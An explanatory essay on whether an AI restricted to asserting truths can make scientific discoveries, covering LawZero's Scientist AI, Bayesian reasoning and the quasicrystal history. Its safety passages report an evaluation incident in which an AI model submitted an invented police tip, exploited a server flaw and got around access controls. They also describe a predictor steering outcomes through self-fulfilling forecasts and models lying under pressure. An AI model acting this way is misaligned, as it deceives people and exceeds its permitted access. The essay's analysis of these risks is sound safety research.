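# Can an AI that only asserts truths produce new scientific knowledge without acting or experimenting?

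## What it means to restrict an AI to asserting truths

Many AI systems now act on the world by writing and running code, browsing websites and filling in forms. Some AI safety researchers have proposed a different kind of system, one that outputs only statements, or probabilities that statements are true. Such an assertion-only system could not act or gather data. Its supporters expect it to be safer than an AI that pursues goals, and also useful to science. Its usefulness to science is less obvious than it looks, because scientists do much more than state what is true.

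A chemist might ask an assertion-only system whether a new compound, which no patient has ever taken, lowers blood pressure in people. The system's training data include everything published on similar compounds. It might answer that most such compounds fail, or that this one has a 10% chance of working. Either answer could be correct and still leave her not knowing whether the drug works. A better reading of the literature might tell her. Or perhaps nobody can know until some people take the drug and someone measures their blood pressure, in which case it is unclear how much an AI that can do neither can contribute.

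### Truthful, honest and calibrated

The phrase "asserts only truths" covers two standards. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A "belief" here can be just the system's internal estimate, which need not imply a mind. An auditor can check truthfulness by comparing the system's statements with the facts, but checking honesty requires looking inside the system, which is harder because it is often unclear what in there would count as a belief.

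*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms mathematically. Suppose a system is asked for the value of a quantity Y and answers y. The answer is truthful if Y equals y. It is honest if y is the most probable value of Y according to the system's own model of the world, given the information the system has. An answer can meet one definition without meeting the other, because the first depends only on the world and the second only on the model.

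The paper's running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings. The station's wind gauge jams and from then on always shows "no wind". In the paper's version, the system learns of the fault and falls back on the other readings, or on how windy the place usually is. But in the hours before anyone notices the fault, the system answers that there is no wind, because that is its best estimate. This answer is honest but false, and a second wind gauge would help correct it, whereas making the system more honest would not.

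Friedl and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, a capable enough system gives true answers exactly when it gives honest ones. The theorem applies only where the system can guess the right answer from what it can observe, which is in doubt for the untested drug.

A third term, calibrated, applies to probabilities. A system is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out true. Calibration is a property of a whole set of estimates, so a system can have it without being informative about any particular case. If one new compound in ten works, a system that answers "10%" about every new compound is calibrated, but a chemist learns nothing specific to her compound from it. A truthful system can also be uninformative. Evans and colleagues point out that a system with no beliefs and no statements satisfies both of their definitions, so anyone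 who asks for truthfulness must also ask for informative answers.

Researchers sometimes confuse honesty with accuracy. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests presented as measures of honesty measured accuracy, meaning how often a model's beliefs were correct. When they measured the two separately, larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and leading models of the time often lied under pressure. Those models are now old, but the result is a good reason not to infer honesty from a high score on factual questions.

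### Three restrictions that people run together

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it is directed towards. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent chooses these actions based on its beliefs about its surroundings. Because they worry about agents, people who want an AI that merely asserts truths usually want one that is not an agent, but they have at least three different restrictions in mind.

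One restriction requires what the system says to be truthful, or at least honest. A second applies to how developers train it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes never rewarding a system for the effects of people acting on its answers. Training compares the system's estimates only with fixed data and fixed starting assumptions. This method is intended for Scientist AI, a proposed predictor discussed below. A third restriction denies the system access to the internet, tools and laboratories. Earlier work on AI "oracles" mostly used this third restriction, and focused on how to contain a superintelligence that had already been built.

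A system can satisfy any one of these restrictions and violate the others. A chatbot with no internet connection can lie, and a machine that runs a laboratory can report every result faithfully. A predictor that was never rewarded for the consequences of its predictions can still become a component in a program that acts, and Bengio and colleagues say that their safety guarantees do not rule this out.

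The restrictions also limit science in different ways. Cutting off access rules out experiments. Under the rule on training, developers may still add new measurements to the data for a later system, so long as nobody uses them to reward the current one for its effects. The rule on speech makes it harder to propose hypotheses. A hypothesis is put forward for testing without being asserted as true, and most hypotheses worth testing are probably false. A system that could utter only truths could not state one outright. It could still say truthfully that a hypothesis has a 5% chance of being right, or that testing it would be informative. Evans and colleagues would let a truthful AI contradict the scientific consensus if it flags its own doubt and the disagreement, which leaves open who decides whether a statement was true.

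An incident from 2026 shows why anyone would accept the drawbacks of this restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, took unintended actions on real websites. In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and filled in its form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street in question. The page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting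 anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who first heard of it from Anthropic in October.

A rule of truthfulness would have stopped the invented tip, but not most of the other behaviour in Anthropic's report, such as running commands on a server through a software flaw and getting around a fee or an access token to reach data. Those acts involve no assertion that could be false. Anthropic used the other two restrictions. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works, and it began changing how it trains the model.

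The tip also shows how little can separate asserting from acting. The model produced a few sentences of text, as any assertion-only system would, and they became an action because they went into a police form instead of onto a researcher's screen. So whether a system is assertion-only depends partly on where the surrounding software and the people using it send its output.

Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, and one tip that was filed as spam is weak evidence of catastrophe. The argument for restriction depends more on a forecast by Bengio and colleagues, who hold that rewarding systems for their effects on people and the world gives them goals that nobody specified, and that these goals become more dangerous as the systems become more capable. Someone who doubts that forecast will find the loss of experiments much harder to accept.

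### Two kinds of new knowledge

How much this restriction limits the AI depends on what "new scientific knowledge" means. Some new knowledge follows from what people already know, but nobody has drawn the conclusion yet. For example, one paper might report that the chemist's compound blocks a certain enzyme, and another, in a journal she never reads, might report that blocking this enzyme relaxes the arteries of rats. Anyone who puts the two together learns, without further measurement, that there is a specific reason to expect the compound to affect blood pressure.

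Other new knowledge consists of facts that the existing evidence does not settle. For example, published findings may not be enough to determine whether the compound lowers blood pressure in people at a dose they can tolerate.

A similar distinction appears in how Bengio and colleagues describe their predictor. For any fixed set of data and starting assumptions, each claim has one correct probability, which the predictor approximates. More computing power makes the approximation more accurate, but only new data change the correct probability itself. An assertion-only system with enormous computing power could therefore work out a great many undrawn consequences of its data, but it could not go beyond what the data support. Nobody can tell in advance where that limit is, because a question that seems to require an experiment may turn out to be answerable through a cleverer reading of old results.

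Data come from observation or experiment. Observation means recording what happens without changing it, as when the chemist looks up the blood pressure of patients who already take a related drug. An experiment, or intervention, means deliberately changing something and recording what follows, as when she gives the new drug to half of a group of volunteers, chosen by coin toss, and compares the halves. The difference matters because patients who take a drug by choice may differ from everyone else in other ways.

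Experiments are most useful against underdetermination, where the available data fit two or more rival theories equally well. Friedl and colleagues describe an example from AI training. Developers train a system to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer that all happen to be right. A system that predicts whether the code is correct would fit these data perfectly, but so would one that predicts what the engineer would say. The two differ only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to spot. Testing them on one piece of code with a known bug of this kind might tell them apart, even though many more easy examples would not.

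They prove a general result along these lines. Suppose the person or program judging the answers was right throughout training but would err on some case outside it. Then a training method that does not otherwise favour one capable system over another cannot guarantee an honest one. Developers therefore cannot be certain that they have restricted an AI to asserting truths just by marking its answers right or wrong.

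### Bayes' rule and the untested drug

Bayes' rule states how evidence should change a probability. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. The rule starts from the prior probability P(H), which is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and gives the posterior probability P(H given E), its probability after the evidence:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Here P(E) is the overall probability of seeing the evidence, whether the hypothesis is true or not.

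Suppose 10% of compounds like the chemist's lower blood pressure in people, and hers has passed a test on artery tissue in a dish. Suppose also that 80% of the compounds that work pass this test, as do 30% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such compounds, 80 of the 100 that work would pass, along with 270 of the 900 that don't. So 80 of the 350 that pass, or about 23%, work. An assertion-only system with these data should answer that her compound has about a 23% chance of working, and that answer is honest and calibrated.

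Suppose she then runs a trial in people, which shows a benefit for 90% of drugs that work and for 5% of drugs that don't. If the trial shows a benefit, the same arithmetic raises the probability from 23% to about 84%. If it shows none, the probability falls to about 3%. The system can calculate both figures before the trial begins, along with the roughly 24% chance of a positive result. It can also calculate that the two possible posteriors, weighted by their chances, average exactly the 23% it started from. These calculations help in deciding whether to pay for the trial, but the system cannot get from 23% to 84% or to 3% by thinking longer.

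The same terms can describe underdetermination. If useless compounds passed the dish test as often as working ones, a pass would leave the probability at 10%, however many times she repeated the test.

### Four questions to ask of any discovery

Reports that an AI has made a discovery often leave it unclear how much of the work the AI did. It helps to ask whether new data came in, who chose what to measure, who intervened, and who judged the result and changed course.

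If the AI received no new data, the discovery must follow from what was already on record. Confirming that it received none takes some care, because new data can enter unnoticed, for instance when a user pastes last week's trial results into a prompt.

The choice of what to measure limits every later analysis. If the chemist's trial records blood pressure but not strokes, a system that works from her data may never be able to establish whether the drug prevents strokes.

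An experiment, unlike an observation, requires someone to intervene in what is being studied. An AI that only asserts truths cannot intervene, but it can suggest an experiment for a person to run. "This trial would settle the matter" is a statement like any other, and someone else can act on it.

Judging the result can be the hardest part. If the trial shows no benefit, the drug may not work, the dose may have been too low, or half the volunteers may have stopped taking their pills. The result alone is consistent with all three explanations, and Bayes' rule can be used to compare them only if somebody has listed them and given each a probability. Belief revision means deciding what went wrong and changing the hypothesis or the method accordingly. Marchal and colleagues note that philosophers dispute whether AI systems can reflect on and question their own beliefs, and suggest looking instead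 at what the systems do. On that approach, one can at least check whether a system responded to a failed trial by proposing a higher dose, a different drug or the same trial again.

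## Scientist AI, a proposed predictor that runs no experiments

Scientist AI is probably the most detailed plan for an assertion-only system. LawZero, a nonprofit led by the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, is developing it. Its central component would take a statement and return the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. Bengio and his coauthors describe the design in three papers, from February 2025, March 2026 and July 2026. The papers differ in how large a role they give the system in experiments, which greatly affects how much science it could do.

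### Oracles and tools

An AI that only answers questions is called an oracle, and the idea is older than LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites 2012 work on oracles by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and discusses a known difficulty. People act on an oracle's answers, so the answers change the world. If developers trained an oracle to be as accurate as possible over many years, one good strategy would be to give answers that make the world easier to predict.

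Tool AI was a similar proposal. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes it as an AI that only learns from data and has no robotic arm or other way to affect the outside world directly. It would be a mathematical function that turns data into an output such as a probability. Another essay, *Tools want to become agents*, identifies a problem with asking such a tool for plans. If someone asks for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the AI itself. It may be the most capable of them, so the best plan may be to let it act.

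Earlier researchers hoped to contain an oracle, while LawZero wants to train a system that never acquires goals. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent must have intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals to be dangerous. They propose to keep the intelligence, limit the system's means of acting to giving probabilities, and try to avoid giving it goals.

### From text to probabilities

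Most text records what somebody chose to write, which may be false. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore propose rewriting the training data so that each claim carries its source, a step they call contextualization. For example, the data would contain the true statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" rather than the false claim on its own. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them, whereas a system trained on the rewritten data should only learn more about the people who make them.

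In the July 2026 version by Bengio and colleagues, direct measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems enter the data as facts. Nearly everything else, including published scientific theories, enters as a "communication act", a record that someone said something, where and when. The system can therefore give a consensus view a low probability if the measurements are evidence against it.

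It is hard to draw a clear line between the two kinds of record. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but people inferred that from many studies rather than measuring it directly. Somebody has to decide when such a conclusion is secure enough to enter as a fact, and the July paper lets the designers of the rewriting step decide this for some scientific statements. A mistake there could be serious, because the system takes its facts as given.

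For everything else, the system has to infer whether the claim is true. The claim's truth is what statisticians call a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps to explain what people observe. Suppose five papers report that the chemist's compound blocks a certain enzyme. The compound may block it, or four of the papers may have repeated an error in the first. The system would treat "the compound blocks the enzyme" as one possible cause of the five reports, alongside others such as copying, and estimate the probability that the claim is true.

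Bengio and colleagues expect that the truth of a claim will usually be the better explanation for reports of it, since a single fact can account for many reports in different languages and settings, as well as for related measurements. Explaining each report separately takes a longer theory, which their method penalises. In the 2025 version, each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits make that prior about a thousand times smaller. They treat their expectation about truth as an assumption for others to test. It seems least safe where a whole field has relied on the same faulty instrument, because a false claim could then explain the reports as briefly as a true one.

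The system has two main components: an estimator that gives probabilities and a generator that proposes hypotheses, explanations and arguments. (The July paper calls them the Predictor and the Explainer.) For a hard question, the generator would suggest several sets of intermediate statements, and the estimator would judge how probable each statement is and average the answers that the sets lead to. For example, a sketch of a proof may justify more confidence in a mathematical conjecture than a direct guess would.

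This division of labour makes it easier for a system restricted to true statements to propose hypotheses. The generator can put forward a false hypothesis, or even a misleading argument, because its output is not meant as an assertion. The estimator then assigns the hypothesis a probability. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy checker can make good use of advice from a powerful but untrusted source. The comparison works best for mathematics, where a checker can confirm every step of a proof. The estimator can check a claim about an untested drug only against the data it already has.

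The last part of the design, which LawZero's researchers call consequence invariance, is the rule against rewarding the system for the effects of its answers. The rule even forbids choosing between two saved versions of the system by checking which one's predictions came true after release. A later system can still learn how the predictions turned out, but only from ordinary observations in a new round of training.

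### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts. If Scientist AI told a drug company that a compound had a 1% chance of reaching patients, the company might cancel the trial, and the compound would then never reach patients, whether or not it worked. If the system answered 60% instead, the company might run the trial, and the compound could then reach patients. Because the answer affects the outcome, more than one answer can be accurate, and a system with a hidden goal could choose the accurate answer that served its goal without being caught in an error.

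Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a chance of moving up between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance, so every announcement in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards +10 without making an incorrect prediction, by announcing 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

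Consequence invariance rules out this strategy. Up and down are mirror images in this example, so an invariant predictor that pulls the number up at +5 must pull it down equally hard at −5. A predictor steering the number towards +10 would have to pull it up at both. Consequence invariance doesn't rule out steering towards 0, because that is symmetric.

The answer that the system releases should also remain correct once people have seen it. The July paper writes this condition as

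q = Q(y given x, and given that the system announces q)

where Q is the predictor, x the circumstances, y the statement in question and q the probability announced. If several values of q satisfy the condition, ordinary program code outside the predictor chooses among them, by rules that people have written and can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues borrow a related device from the work on oracles. During training they would only ask what the probability of an event would be if the system were to give a certain answer, for many different answers. They concede that nobody yet knows how to make sure that the replies to such hypothetical questions are accurate.

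This problem does not arise in much of science, because a prediction cannot change facts such as whether a compound relaxes an artery. But predictions can influence which compounds people test, and therefore what they discover.

### Two theories that fit all the data

In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues consider two theories, A and B, that fit all past observations equally well. Scientist AI would average over the two and would not look for an experiment to decide between them. They add that it has no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world, and that users could not give it one. Suppose a chemical reaction has a 90% chance of working under A and a 10% chance under B. If the theories are equally probable, the system would answer 50%. This is the right probability on the evidence, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to try the reaction.

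In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues give the system a more active part in a cycle of research. The system assigns probabilities to the theories that could explain the existing data and proposes experiments that are likely to tell those theories apart. People carry out or simulate the experiments, the results are added to the data, and the cycle repeats. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue that scientific research may not need agents at all, even when it involves experiments.

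The two accounts seem compatible. A system with no drive to settle a question could still calculate what would settle it, if somebody asks. But someone who read only the footnote would underestimate how useful the system might be, and they might miss how much of the cycle depends on people if they read only the 2025 paper.

The 2025 paper prefers experiments with a high information gain, meaning those expected to reduce the uncertainty between theories the most. Its definition is in words, but the usual formula is short. It starts from a measure of uncertainty called entropy, in bits. For theories with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

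H = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + …)

Two theories at 50% each have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as an unseen toss of a fair coin. If one theory is certain, the entropy is 0. The information gain of an experiment that can either succeed or fail is the entropy now, minus the average entropy afterwards:

Information gain = H(now) − [P(success) × H(after success) + P(failure) × H(after failure)]

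If theories A and B each have a 50% probability, and an experiment has a 90% chance of success under both, Bayes' rule leaves them at 50% each whether the experiment succeeds or fails. The entropy over the theories stays at 1 bit, so the information gain is 0 bits, even though the experiment's outcome is uncertain.

If theories A and B are equally likely, an experiment with a 90% chance of success if A is right and a 10% chance if B is right has a 50% chance of success overall. A success raises the probability of A to 90%, and a failure lowers it to 10%. Either result reduces the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, an information gain of about 0.53 bits. A second run of the same experiment would add only about 0.21 bits on average, because one theory would already be much more likely than the other.

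The chemist's trial comes out close to this. With a 23% chance that her drug works, her uncertainty is 0.776 bits. The trial would reduce it to 0.302 bits on average, an information gain of 0.474 bits.

These calculations don't require running an experiment. In the 2025 plan, a program would select a possible experiment, pick a theory at random according to its probability, and then pick an outcome at random according to that theory. It would divide the outcome's probability under the theory by its overall probability and take the base-2 logarithm. For theory A, a success gives a ratio of 0.9 to 0.5, or 0.85 bits, and a failure gives 0.1 to 0.5, or −2.32 bits. Theory B gives the same two values with success and failure exchanged. Over many imagined runs, the average approaches 0.53 bits. One neural network would learn to estimate such averages from the imagined runs, and another would learn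 to propose experiments that score highly.

"This experiment would be informative" can therefore be a true statement, even though the outcome stays unknown until someone runs the experiment and looks.

The calculation also depends on which theories are on the list. If A and B are both wrong, an experiment that separates them well may only make people confident in a wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, since one can never be sure of having found them all. They suggest giving the system every theory that scientists have already proposed. It might still miss a better one that nobody has thought of.

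If all this worked, the AI would strongly influence what to measure, but people would still run the experiments, and new data would come only through them. Both would help judge the results. The AI could update the probabilities of the theories on its list, but people would have to notice when a broken instrument had caused a result or when the list was missing a theory.

### Objections to a predictor that never acts

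Some critics argue that a system cannot learn what causes what without acting. When patients choose whether to take a drug, a confounder such as income may affect both their choice and their health. More records of such patients would not show whether the drug itself helps.

One answer is that a fixed dataset can include other people's experiments. Bengio and colleagues intend to include medical studies and replicated experimental measurements. If researchers once assigned a drug by coin toss, their records contain causal information that even an AI that has never acted can use. Assumptions also help. The July paper rules out causal models in which an effect comes before its cause. What people have written about causes is also evidence, though not always good evidence. So the objection seems too strong. Causal knowledge often requires that somebody has intervened, but it need not be the AI.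 The objection does hold for questions, often the ones scientists most want answered, on which nobody has done the relevant experiment and no safe assumption can replace it.

Another worry is that errors will build up in a system that gets no feedback from the world. There are some grounds for this, because the 2025 version of the plan would train the estimator partly on synthetic data, which is generated from the system's own theories. This data can teach the estimator to work out a theory's consequences more accurately, but it provides no new evidence about whether the theory is true. If the theory is slightly wrong, the data will be too. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that rare errors in a model can grow when developers train another system on simulations from it. They propose that the system consider many theories, so that it becomes less confident where the theories disagree.

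That remedy does not correct an error that all the theories share. Only new observations would expose it, and under consequence invariance the system could not learn from these until its next round of training. It does not carry memories from one question to the next, so its mistakes should not accumulate between rounds, but it would keep making the same ones. How much this matters depends on how often LawZero could afford to retrain it.

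In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen objects that people who rely on tools will lose out to people who use agents. An agent can choose which data to learn from, so it can learn more from the same amount of effort. Branwen argues that agents will therefore be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful.

In reply, Bengio and colleagues propose to leave the predictor unchanged and put any agency in separate program code, which they call a scaffold. The scaffold could search the web, query databases and run simulations. The predictor would receive the results as background to the current question but would not be trained on them. The researchers leave the design of a full agent of this kind to future work, and they warn that training the predictor on its own interactions would bring back the danger they want to avoid.

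Whether this is enough to compete probably depends on the science. A drug trial can take years, so having a person read the proposal first adds little delay. Experiments on software can take seconds, and requiring a person to approve each one would slow the work enormously. Researchers in such fields would have a strong reason to remove the person. According to the 2025 paper, the leading AI companies are concentrating on agents. This is what one would expect from Branwen's argument, although the companies may have other reasons.

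The objection most relevant to science is that the system and the people who carry out its proposals together form an agent. The system chooses the experiments, people run them, and the results shape its next proposals. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and then doing what it answers.

Defenders of oracles reply that agents are dangerous because they choose outputs to bring about some result, and would choose differently if people were going to respond differently. An honest predictor's answer depends only on the evidence, so it stays the same even if people ignore it or do the opposite, except when predictions are self-fulfilling. This difference is real, and it holds well for questions such as whether a compound blocks an enzyme.

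It holds less well for a component that proposes experiments. The 2025 plan would train that component to favour experiments with a high information gain, which would reward it for the predicted effect of people following its advice. The July paper forbids rewarding the predictor for predicted effects, so the component would apparently have to sit outside the predictor, where the paper's safety argument does not apply. The 2025 paper describes a related risk, that the AI might tamper with its sources of information. It proposes excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and having the system check each proposal for danger.

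This objection is therefore partly answered as far as safety is concerned. Defenders and critics of Scientist AI may not disagree much about knowledge either. If people and the predictor together observe, intervene and learn from the result, then the combination does the science, rather than the predictor alone.

### What the safety theorem leaves out, and what exists so far

Before releasing an answer, Scientist AI would estimate how much doing so would raise the chance of a harm its designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. If the increase were too large, it would withhold the answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. If the procedure had a 55% chance of working, but releasing that figure had a 30% chance of leading to harm, the user would see only "noprediction". This guardrail could also block honest work on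 toxins or pathogens.

The theorem in the July paper gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would get dangerous answers past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and C the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The chance is at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

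Nobody can currently compute R or C directly. The case for a tiny R is that serious harm would take many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a predictor supervising a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 predictors would make all 10,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and real errors may well not be independent, because one blind spot about a kind of manipulation could produce thousands of them.

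The theorem does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, agents built on top of one, several predictors that interact, or attacks through cleverly worded questions. It also does not cover honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, which are the errors a scientist would worry about most. A predictor that was wrong about the safety of one drug could do harm without being dangerous in the theorem's sense. The paper's separate case for the predictor's accuracy assumes, but does not prove, that training brings its answers close to the correct probabilities.

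LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the theorem as showing no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be right for questions about a fixed body of data. But a system that runs no experiments would obtain new data more slowly than one that does, and the theorem doesn't account for that difference.

None of the three papers describes a finished Scientist AI or a discovery made with one. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that they were testing each component at increasing scale. The July paper lists requirements for the step that rewrites the training data, but gives no complete algorithm for it. The 2025 paper proposed first adapting an existing model to serve as a guardrail for other AIs. In the longer term, LawZero wants to train the system from scratch instead of starting from a language model that has learned to imitate people.

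By December 2026, LawZero had reported a joint commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany, along with support from the chipmaker NVIDIA and private donors. LawZero expects Scientist AI to generate hypotheses for researchers in medicine, climate science and other fields. Other AI systems have already proposed hypotheses that people then tested in the laboratory, but their developers built them on ordinary language models, without LawZero's restrictions on training.

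## Quasicrystals and the problem of judging a new claim true

If an AI may assert only truths, somebody has to decide which statements are true, and for a new scientific claim this can take years. In April 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman found evidence of an arrangement of atoms that his colleagues considered impossible. He was right, and he received the 2011 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery, but hardly anyone believed him for two years, and some eminent scientists remained unconvinced for much longer. Participants have dated most of the steps from discovery to acceptance, so we can ask what a truthful AI should have said at each one.

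### The pattern and the rule against it

Shechtman was on leave from the Technion in Israel, working with a group at the US National Bureau of Standards that studied aluminium alloys made by very rapid cooling. *Discovery of quasicrystals* (Gratias and Quiquandon, 2019) says that the project covered alloys with up to about 10% of a second metal, and that Shechtman himself decided to try higher concentrations. On 8 April he put a sample with one manganese atom for every six of aluminium under an electron microscope.

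Electrons behave like waves. When they pass through regularly spaced atoms, they reinforce one another only in certain directions and produce a diffraction pattern of bright dots. Sharp dots mean that the regularity extends a long way. Shechtman's dots were as sharp as those from good crystals, but they lay in rings of ten. He wrote "10 Fold ???" next to exposure 1725 in his notebook. He then tilted the sample and found that the material itself had five-fold symmetry about several axes and three-fold and two-fold symmetry about others, the same combination as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces.

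An arrangement has five-fold symmetry if it looks the same after a turn of 72°. A repeating pattern cannot have this symmetry, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011) sketches a proof. Suppose a repeating pattern had centres of five-fold symmetry, and let A and B be two that are as close together as any. Turning the pattern by 72° about A moves B to another centre. Turning it by 72° the other way about B moves A to another. These two new centres are only 0.38 times as far apart as A and B, which contradicts the choice of A and B. With turns of 90° the new centres are as far apart as A and B, and with turns of 60° they coincide, so neither case leads to a contradiction.

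The proof applies only to repeating patterns. Crystallographers applied it to all crystals because they defined a crystal as a solid whose atoms form a repeating pattern. They also believed that only a repeating pattern could produce sharp dots. Lifshitz's *Quasicrystals: A Matter of Definition* (2003) describes the idea that all order in crystals comes from repetition as universally accepted, "though never proven". Gratias and Quiquandon call the belief about sharp dots a fallacy, and they discuss a function that makes this easy to see:

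f(x) = cos x + cos(√2 × x)

The function is the sum of two pure waves, so an instrument that separates frequencies would show two sharp lines. But the function never repeats. It equals 2 when x is 0, and for it to equal 2 again, both x and √2 × x would have to be whole multiples of 2π. Then √2 would be a ratio of two whole numbers, which it is not.

So a solid could in principle produce a diffraction pattern with sharp dots and five-fold symmetry if its atoms were arranged in an orderly way that never repeated. Shechtman didn't know this. In the American Physical Society's *Metallic Phase with Long-Range Orientational Order and No Translational Symmetry*, he recalls that he was sure a common crystal defect had not caused the diffraction pattern, but had no idea what had.

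### A theory without a material

Other people already had much of the explanation. In 1974 the mathematician Roger Penrose described two tiles that cover a plane in an orderly pattern that never repeats. The crystallographer Alan Mackay drew circles, representing atoms, at the corners of such tiles and used the drawing to diffract light. In 1982 he published the result, a pattern of dots with ten-fold symmetry. A year earlier he had warned that nature might contain such patterns and that they "might go unrecognized if unexpected".

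The physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt were working on a three-dimensional version when Steinhardt saw Shechtman's paper before it was published and recognised the match. They published their theory on 24 December 1984, a few weeks after Shechtman's paper came out, and called such solids quasicrystals.

This theory showed that Shechtman's pattern was possible. It needed no new measurements, since mathematicians had for decades studied functions that almost repeat. An assertion-only system with enough computing power might therefore have worked it out before 1982, which would have been very useful to Shechtman. But the theory could not show that any real material had such a structure, or which metals to melt together. It also fit his alloy imperfectly. According to Gratias and Quiquandon, the calculated patterns matched the observed ones along the five-fold and three-fold directions,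 but had too many dots along the two-fold direction. Shechtman's alloy turned out to have a related structure. A couple of years later, other researchers found different alloys with the structure that Levine and Steinhardt had modelled.

### From a photograph to a fact

Ludwik Fleck, a Polish microbiologist, argued in *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935) that communities establish facts, and that a community's training shapes what its members can see. His main example was a blood test for syphilis, which became reliable through small adjustments in many laboratories.

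Crystallographers had learned to explain odd diffraction patterns by twinning, in which crystals grow together at an angle and the dots in their patterns overlap. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Crystals of golden proportions* (2011), the head of Shechtman's laboratory gave him a textbook to read, and his boss, as Shechtman remembers it, asked him to leave the research group. After he published, crystallographers in several countries realised they had seen similar patterns and taken them for twins. They went back to their old notes, and materials with eight-fold and twelve-fold patterns soon followed.

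An AI trained on the literature of 1982 could not have found those notes. Researchers had either left the evidence unpublished or published it as evidence of twinned crystals, so even an AI that perfectly understood everything in print would have thought five-fold order was rarer than it was.

Shechtman's claim became more credible as other people joined the work. In 1984 Ilan Blech, a colleague from the Technion, devised a model that could produce dots in the right places. He and Shechtman sent a long manuscript to the *Journal of Applied Physics*, which rejected it. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* attributes the rejection to a likely lack of interest to physicists, so the journal doesn't seem to have judged the claim false. John Cahn, a senior scientist at the Bureau, had at first told Shechtman that he was looking at twins. Cahn changed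 his mind after seeing all the data together, and he brought in Denis Gratias, a French crystallographer. The four published a three-page paper in *Physical Review Letters* in November 1984.

The philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward drew a distinction in *Saving the Phenomena* (1988) that helps show what these people were adding. Data are the records that an instrument produces, such as a set of thermometer readings. A phenomenon is the stable feature of the world that scientists infer from them, such as the melting point of lead. Exposure 1725 was data, and the phenomenon was the alloy's five-fold order over long distances. To infer a phenomenon from data, researchers have to rule out other ways the data could have arisen, and it helps if different methods lead to the same result.

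Munro's *Quasicrystals*, a short history of the discovery, explains how to test for twins. It takes five crystals to imitate five-fold symmetry, so the symmetry should disappear if an experimenter narrows the beam until it no longer covers all five. In Shechtman's alloy, the symmetry remained at about 10 nanometres, the smallest region anyone examined. Gratias also argued against twins from the pattern itself. Each twin is an ordinary repeating crystal and should contribute rows of evenly spaced dots, but the pattern had no such rows in any direction.

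A French laboratory then made the alloy independently and, in January 1985, obtained the first high-resolution images of it. Gratias and Quiquandon hold that these images definitively ruled out twinning, though Gratias had a stake in the matter. *Comment on 3D Penrose Tiling of the Icosahedral Quasicrystalline Phase* (2015) is more cautious, arguing that Shechtman's samples were too imperfect to exclude twinning.

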